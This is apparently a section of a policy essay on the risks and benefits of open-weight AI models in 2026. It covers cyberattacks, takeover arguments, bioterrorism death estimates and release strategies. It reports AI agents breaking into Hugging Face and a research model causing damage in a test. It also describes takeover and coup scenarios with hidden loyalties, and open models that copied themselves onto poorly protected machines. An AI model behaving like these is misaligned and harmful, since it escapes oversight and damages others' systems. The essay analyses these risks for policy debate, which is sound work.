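In April, some people expected a disaster if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster". In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) made the more limited forecast that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that owners had not yet repaired.

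Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the predictions of disaster were failing. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for six weeks, and he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. He also argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but of a familiar kind.

Six weeks is too short to show this, because victims may discover a break-in months later and often can't tell whether the intruder used AI, let alone which model. The bigger problem is that we can't infer from a quiet September how much harm a leak in April would have done. Defenders had already been searching for flaws for 140 days when GLM-5.3 came out. September may have been quiet because of that work, in which case a leak in April would have been considerably worse, or because the danger had been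 exaggerated, in which case a leak would have mattered less.

The calm ended in late October, when companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to speak of "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

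In a podcast episode, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand began to ask whether they had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it, and said he was not a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability rather than a collapse.

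His best reason for not expecting a collapse is that an attack takes more than a software flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a test website that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have had to get victims to visit the site. That extra step makes attacks harder, but criminals already trick people into opening links every day.

Black October is weak evidence for either side. A disclosure often means a defender found the flaw before an attacker did, so a wave of disclosures may show that the head start is helping defenders, though late. Cryptocurrency companies were losing large sums to hackers long before these models existed, as Lambert notes, so the Binance theft is weak evidence about AI.

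The number of flaws that attackers exploit is more informative. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, the French technology site Clubic reported. At that rate, the number exploited would be about 1,400 for 2026, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025.

The visible harm by November was therefore closer to Chmura's forecast than to either a disaster or no problem at all. Attackers seem to have exploited about twice as many flaws, but they did not exploit a larger share of the flaws available. The count leaves out flaws that only attackers know about, and attackers may still exploit some of those disclosed in October. It also can't show how much of the increase came from open models.

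### What a few months can repair

A head start of four to six months is most useful where one supplier can do all the work. If Google finds a flaw in its email service, it can repair its own servers without users having to install anything. A browser that updates itself can protect most of its users within days.

The head start is much less useful for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has closed, or a factory controller that the owner can switch off only once a year. Nobody can repair these in time, but their owners can disconnect them from the internet or restrict who may reach them, which takes days. Owners need only a general warning to do this, even if nobody has found the particular flaw. The programmer jyn is hopeful about the larger job, because leading AI models can now find and repair flaws faster than people can. In September, jyn gave the industry about a year to finish.

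Other dangers have no ready fix. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast, but the first approvals in rich countries still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most of the world waited longer. Six months' warning that an open model could help someone design a pathogen would give defenders enough time to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but not to protect everyone from a disease that doesn't exist yet.

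Nobody knows how long it would take to prepare for an AI system that might escape human control, because nobody knows what would fix the problem. A developer that found clear signs of this danger in its own model could warn the world six months before an open model became equally dangerous. Governments could use those months to stop further releases, if they could agree to, but they could not count on having a technical solution in that time.

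## Could wide access make the world safer than a few careful developers?

People who want to delay the spread of powerful models assume that the world is safer while few people have them, but many companies and researchers believe the opposite. On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights hosted on Microsoft's website. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Replit and OpenClaw, though Anthropic did not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models.

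The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one. They also warn that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology in the hands of a few companies, any of which could fail.

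An older and more ambitious argument is that it hardly matters if some people run dangerous AI systems, as long as well-behaved systems have far more resources.

### Can good AI outweigh bad?

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies an argument from board games to AI. In some games, the second player cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method. Suppose that well-aligned AI systems control 99% of the world's resources and badly aligned systems control 1%. The well-aligned systems can copy anything the badly aligned ones do to gain influence, such as investing money, building factories or doing research, on 99 times the scale. If that is right, the well-aligned systems should still have about 99% of the influence many years later.

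This is the **strategy-stealing assumption**. It is useful in a world of many developers because it requires only the people who control most of the resources to be careful. Christiano proposed it as an assumption to examine, and it can fail in several ways.

**Attack may be much cheaper than defence.** Defenders with 99 times the attackers' resources can afford to spend $50 to stop every $1 of attack, but not $200. Defence can cost far more than attack when the attacker chooses the target. Someone with $1 million who could attack any of 1,000 hospitals might force each of them to spend $1 million on protection. In software, costs can also favour defenders, because one repair to a popular program protects everyone who installs it.

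**Well-behaved systems follow rules.** An honest company's AI won't blackmail an official or break into a competitor's network, and it may have to wait for a person to approve its plans. A fixed handicap does little harm. If caution made well-behaved systems 20% less effective, their effective share would fall only from 99% to 98.8%. A difference in growth rates is more serious. If the careless systems' resources grew 10% faster every month, they would catch up in about four years.

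Some harms can't be undone. If a badly aligned system releases a deadly virus, a well-aligned system gains nothing by releasing another one. It could threaten to retaliate, but that deters only an attacker who wants to survive. Well-aligned systems therefore have to prevent the attack or limit the damage, and they may fail even with 99% of the resources.

**The systems with most of the resources may not be aligned.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the richest AI companies. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who created the Redis database, also expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, probably during a test. People may also give resources to a badly behaved system, for example by letting it access their bank account.

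The last of these problems affects closed models as much as open ones. If the leaders' own systems are unsafe, Christiano's argument fails no matter who else has a copy.

### Weights without computing power

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone the chips to run it. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries combined. A person who downloads GLM-5.3 can run a few copies on a rented server, while a large company can run many thousands of copies of a better model.

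This supports Christiano's argument where the outcome depends on scale. Someone who wanted to outdo a leading laboratory at research, or fight its systems for control of a country's networks, would need a great deal of computing power. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, far more than a home computer could run at a useful speed.

But some harms need very little computing. The $6,000 home machine described in section 2 generates about 1.7 million tokens a day, or more than a dozen novels. A person trying to grow a virus in a makeshift laboratory could read only a tiny part of that, so more chips would hardly help someone limited by skill, materials and time. Computing power matters more for a computer attack. A home machine could work on one for weeks, but an attacker in a hurry could rent a faster machine.

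The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore more convincing as a reply to fears of an AI takeover by open models than to fears of terrorism. It also requires the leaders to keep their own weights secure. Sanfilippo points out that even the most secret model is only a few terabytes of data, which one person with access could leak. A thief, like someone who downloads an open model, would not get the leaders' chips, but a leak would be as bad as a release for harms that need little computing.

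### What openness gives defenders

Much of the best evidence on how well safeguards work exists because researchers could download models and change them. People who can only send questions to a hosted model can't inspect its internal workings, retrain it to stop refusing requests or test the effects of tampering. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as one of the main benefits of open models that more people can find and fix flaws.

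This research can also help attackers, as the work that led to abliteration did. A closed developer could provide many of the same benefits by letting trusted outsiders study its models in depth, but it could also turn away researchers whose findings might embarrass it.

Open models also give their users independence. A hospital running one can keep patient records on its own machines, and no company or government can suddenly cut off its access to the model. Under the US government's June 2026 order, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models for 18 days, while anyone running an open model could keep working.

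Security teams have an even stronger reason to want this independence. When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face study the attack, the company turned to GLM-5.2. Sanfilippo adds that many volunteers who maintain open-source software are outside the vetted programmes. They can't find all the bugs in their own code, while attackers can train an open model to look for them. On this view, restricting access creates the imbalance between attackers and defenders that it is supposed to prevent.

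The strength of this argument depends on timing. Once attackers have a capable model, withholding an equally good one mostly hurts people who obey the rules. But the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability gives that ability to attackers and defenders at once, and defenders usually need longer to use it. In the reply to the letter that Anthropic published, Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

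*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. For hacking in 2026, it did a bit of both. The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders less than five months, but that was long enough for companies with good engineers to repair many flaws.

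The letter's argument therefore works well against a permanent ban on models whose abilities are already widespread, but it is a much less convincing reason to publish the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

### Who ends up with the power?

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes the best-known case that restricting AI would itself be dangerous. Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, was replying to a white paper that suggested licensing the developers of the most advanced models. The argument goes like this:

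1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people won't use it to do harm.
2. A regulator who demands such a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a limited service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, so do they, perhaps even more than the governments that are supposed to regulate them.
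4. Everyone who wants power then tries to get the full model. Rich organisations train their own, ambitious people take jobs where they will have access, and criminals use bribery, blackmail or theft.

Howard thinks the result is that powerful and ruthless people have the technology and the public can't defend itself. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. If everyone had the best models, some would misuse them, but "most people are not Bad Guys", and experts everywhere could work on defences.

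The third step is the most important, and it has partly failed so far. The public has had models about half a year behind the best ones on sale, so the gap Howard feared has stayed fairly small. Howard could reasonably reply that it stayed small because companies kept publishing weights and governments didn't stop them. But having the weights doesn't remove the difference in power if a few companies and countries own most of the chips.

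Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But an OpenAI research model that the company never meant to release did serious damage during a test, and a law that covered only finished products would not have covered it. It also doesn't help much that most people mean well if one person can start an epidemic.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought made the fear of concentrated power more specific by describing how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems could do those people's jobs and obey one leader. An insider might also train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts, or let only a small circle use the best AI for planning and hacking.

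This is a serious objection to relying on careful developers, because the danger is greatest when developers are few and fully in control. Monitoring and off switches protect the public from a rogue user, but they give even more power to whoever operates them. A careful developer would also have to avoid abusing that power, which outsiders can't easily check.

Open weights would help with only part of this danger. They make it harder for a small group to have sole access to a powerful model. They also let outsiders search a published model for hidden loyalties, but not the private version an army uses. A citizen with a model several months old could do very little against a government that had replaced its soldiers with machines. Courts, legislatures, auditors and competing companies would be better placed to resist, and they could get access to strong models without everyone else getting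 it.

Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. In the same reply, he says the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Neither banning open models nor publishing more of them would reduce that danger.

Others object to the companies' power but don't want to publish everything. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. Sanfilippo wants an international organisation to judge whether models are safe, because nobody chose the heads of AI companies to make such decisions for humanity.

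These proposals deal with the objection more directly than open weights do, but nobody has yet built either institution on the necessary scale. Alexander worries in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who depend on a few companies' AI could become "corporate serfs", and says the ways to avoid this without open weights are "fewer and harder".

Each side accuses the other of protecting its business. A critic quoted by The Next Web said Anthropic was reluctant to sign because open models compete with its commercial strategy. But Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers for them. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are true.

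### Biology, where defence is slow

Wide access is hardest to defend in biology, and the letter doesn't mention biological weapons. A company can repair its website within hours, but protecting everyone from a new virus means developing a vaccine, testing it, making billions of doses and persuading people to take them. AI might greatly speed up vaccine development but help little with the other steps. Amodei therefore expects attackers to have a large advantage if models can help people make pandemic viruses from widely available materials.

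Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Soon afterward, in mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had it. In most years nobody would die, but in a very bad year millions would.

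The sum is simple:

expected deaths a year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

Greenblatt used COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as the example. For such pandemics to add an average of 100,000 deaths a year, the added chance of one each year has to be 100,000 / 30,000,000, or about 0.33%, which is one extra pandemic every 300 years. Greenblatt put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1%, which by itself gives only a little over 30,000 deaths a year. The rest could come from the possibility of a much deadlier pandemic or of one attack inspiring others, both of which Greenblatt mentions.

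Other estimates differ a lot. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers epidemics started by one person or a very small group. In its scenario, AI teaches an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises by a smaller factor, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists. About one attempt in five spreads widely.

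That adds about 12,000 deaths a year, or nearly 50,000 if AI also helps attackers find new viruses. Righetti's added chance of an epidemic is more than twice what Greenblatt's total requires, but Righetti's typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people instead of 30 million. The two therefore disagree mainly about how many people an epidemic would kill. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities.

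| Added yearly chance | Where it comes from | Expected deaths a year if the pandemic kills 30 million | If it kills 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Invented, for a reader who thinks attackers nearly always fail | 3,000 | 250 |
| 0.1% | Slightly below Greenblatt's stated figure | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.33% | Needed for Greenblatt's total | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.85% | Righetti | 255,000 | 21,000 |
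| 1.2% | Expert survey | 360,000 | 30,000 |

Righetti's own total is lower than the table's because it comes from thousands of simulated cases, and multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the product. The last row is too high in the 30 million column because the experts were also counting much smaller epidemics. Even allowing for that, the plausible answers range from hundreds of deaths a year to hundreds of thousands, so 100,000 is only a rough estimate.

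### Grounds for doubt

The largest public trial so far did not show that AI makes novices more likely to complete core laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, which used five tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models, including some without their biological safeguards. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

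That is about five people against four, so the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks taken separately, most notably growing cells, which suggests a modest benefit. And the models dated from summer 2025. Still, the result surprised the experts, as the median virologist had expected 40% of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

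AI helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical problems in virology, their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The two studies are compatible, because a person can learn why an experiment failed and still lack the manual skill to make it work. AI may also help most after someone has basic laboratory skills, which would make trained people more dangerous before it made beginners dangerous.

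The record of past bioterrorism is another reason for doubt. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism killed no one. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person. Alexander also expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, which would frighten governments into banning the models.

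Alexander admits that this warning might never come, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly. Suppose there is one serious attempt every two years on average, and models take a year to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody makes an attempt during that year is about 61%. An attack with a virus that spreads well may also be too large to serve as a small warning, because the virus, unlike anthrax sent in letters, passes from person to person.

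### Why Greenblatt still doesn't oppose release

Greenblatt concluded that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm. Greenblatt's main worry is an AI takeover, and open models both help outside researchers prevent one and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

Greenblatt expected AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average, or around 1.6 billion people, mostly through a takeover. Against a danger that large, preventing 100,000 deaths requires reducing it by only one part in 16,000. But if open models increased the danger of a takeover by the same fraction, for example by speeding up AI research at careless companies, the expected deaths from open models would double. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether one thinks open models make a takeover more or less likely.

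Greenblatt didn't campaign for release, and would oppose it in principle once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and spread without human help. Open models are closer to surviving and spreading without human help than they were in 2025. In the tests described in section 6, some broke into poorly protected machines and copied themselves when told to.

### Between open and closed

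**Staged release** is a middle option between publishing everything and keeping everything private, in which developers give more people access step by step. A company might let a few testers use a model, then offer it through a monitored service, and publish the weights months later if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months.

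Each step except the last can be reversed, so waiting is useful only if the company is prepared to stop. The length of the wait should also depend on the danger. Three months might be enough to fix a popular browser but not to prepare for a pandemic. Competition makes waiting harder, because a rival may publish first.

**Vetted access** means giving a model only to people with a good reason to use it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. It suits biology better than cybersecurity because relatively few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and most of them work at institutions that can vouch for them. Millions of people write software that needs protection, including volunteers with no employer to vouch for them.

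A developer can give vetted users a model's weights or only let them send requests to its servers. Sharing the weights allows deeper research but is much riskier. If each of ten organisations had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10%. With a hundred organisations, it would be about 63%.

Vetting also gives someone the power to decide who counts as trustworthy. If only the developer decides, Howard's objection still applies. A public body with clear rules and a right of appeal would be better, though slower. Özcan and colleagues want developers to have common standards for when openness is justified and when restraint is necessary. Gomes warns that people who have no legal way to use a good model may turn to smuggled chips or unsupervised providers. With subsidised access to monitored computers,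 more of these people would use models under supervision, but Gomes would rather allow open weights and build checks into the chips that run them.

The third option is to **hold back only some abilities**, for example by filtering virology out of the training data and publishing the resulting model. A teacher or programmer would lose almost nothing. Sanfilippo thinks a model with such a gap couldn't fill it just by reading, because it can read only so much text at once. That is too optimistic for short tasks, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given summaries of the relevant papers. Sanfilippo may be right about projects that require years of accumulated knowledge.

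Greenblatt guessed that filtering might cut the biological risk by a factor of two or three, and that strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of it as long as models helped only amateurs. If the checks prevented 70% of the deaths and filtering halved the rest, expected deaths would fall from 100,000 a year to 15,000.

Both measures are compatible with open weights, and Howard argued for something like the second. If terrorists can use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, securing all such printers is a big job, but a much smaller one than policing every computer. However, a government would have to tighten checks on DNA before a company publishes a model to protect people from whoever downloads it on the first day.
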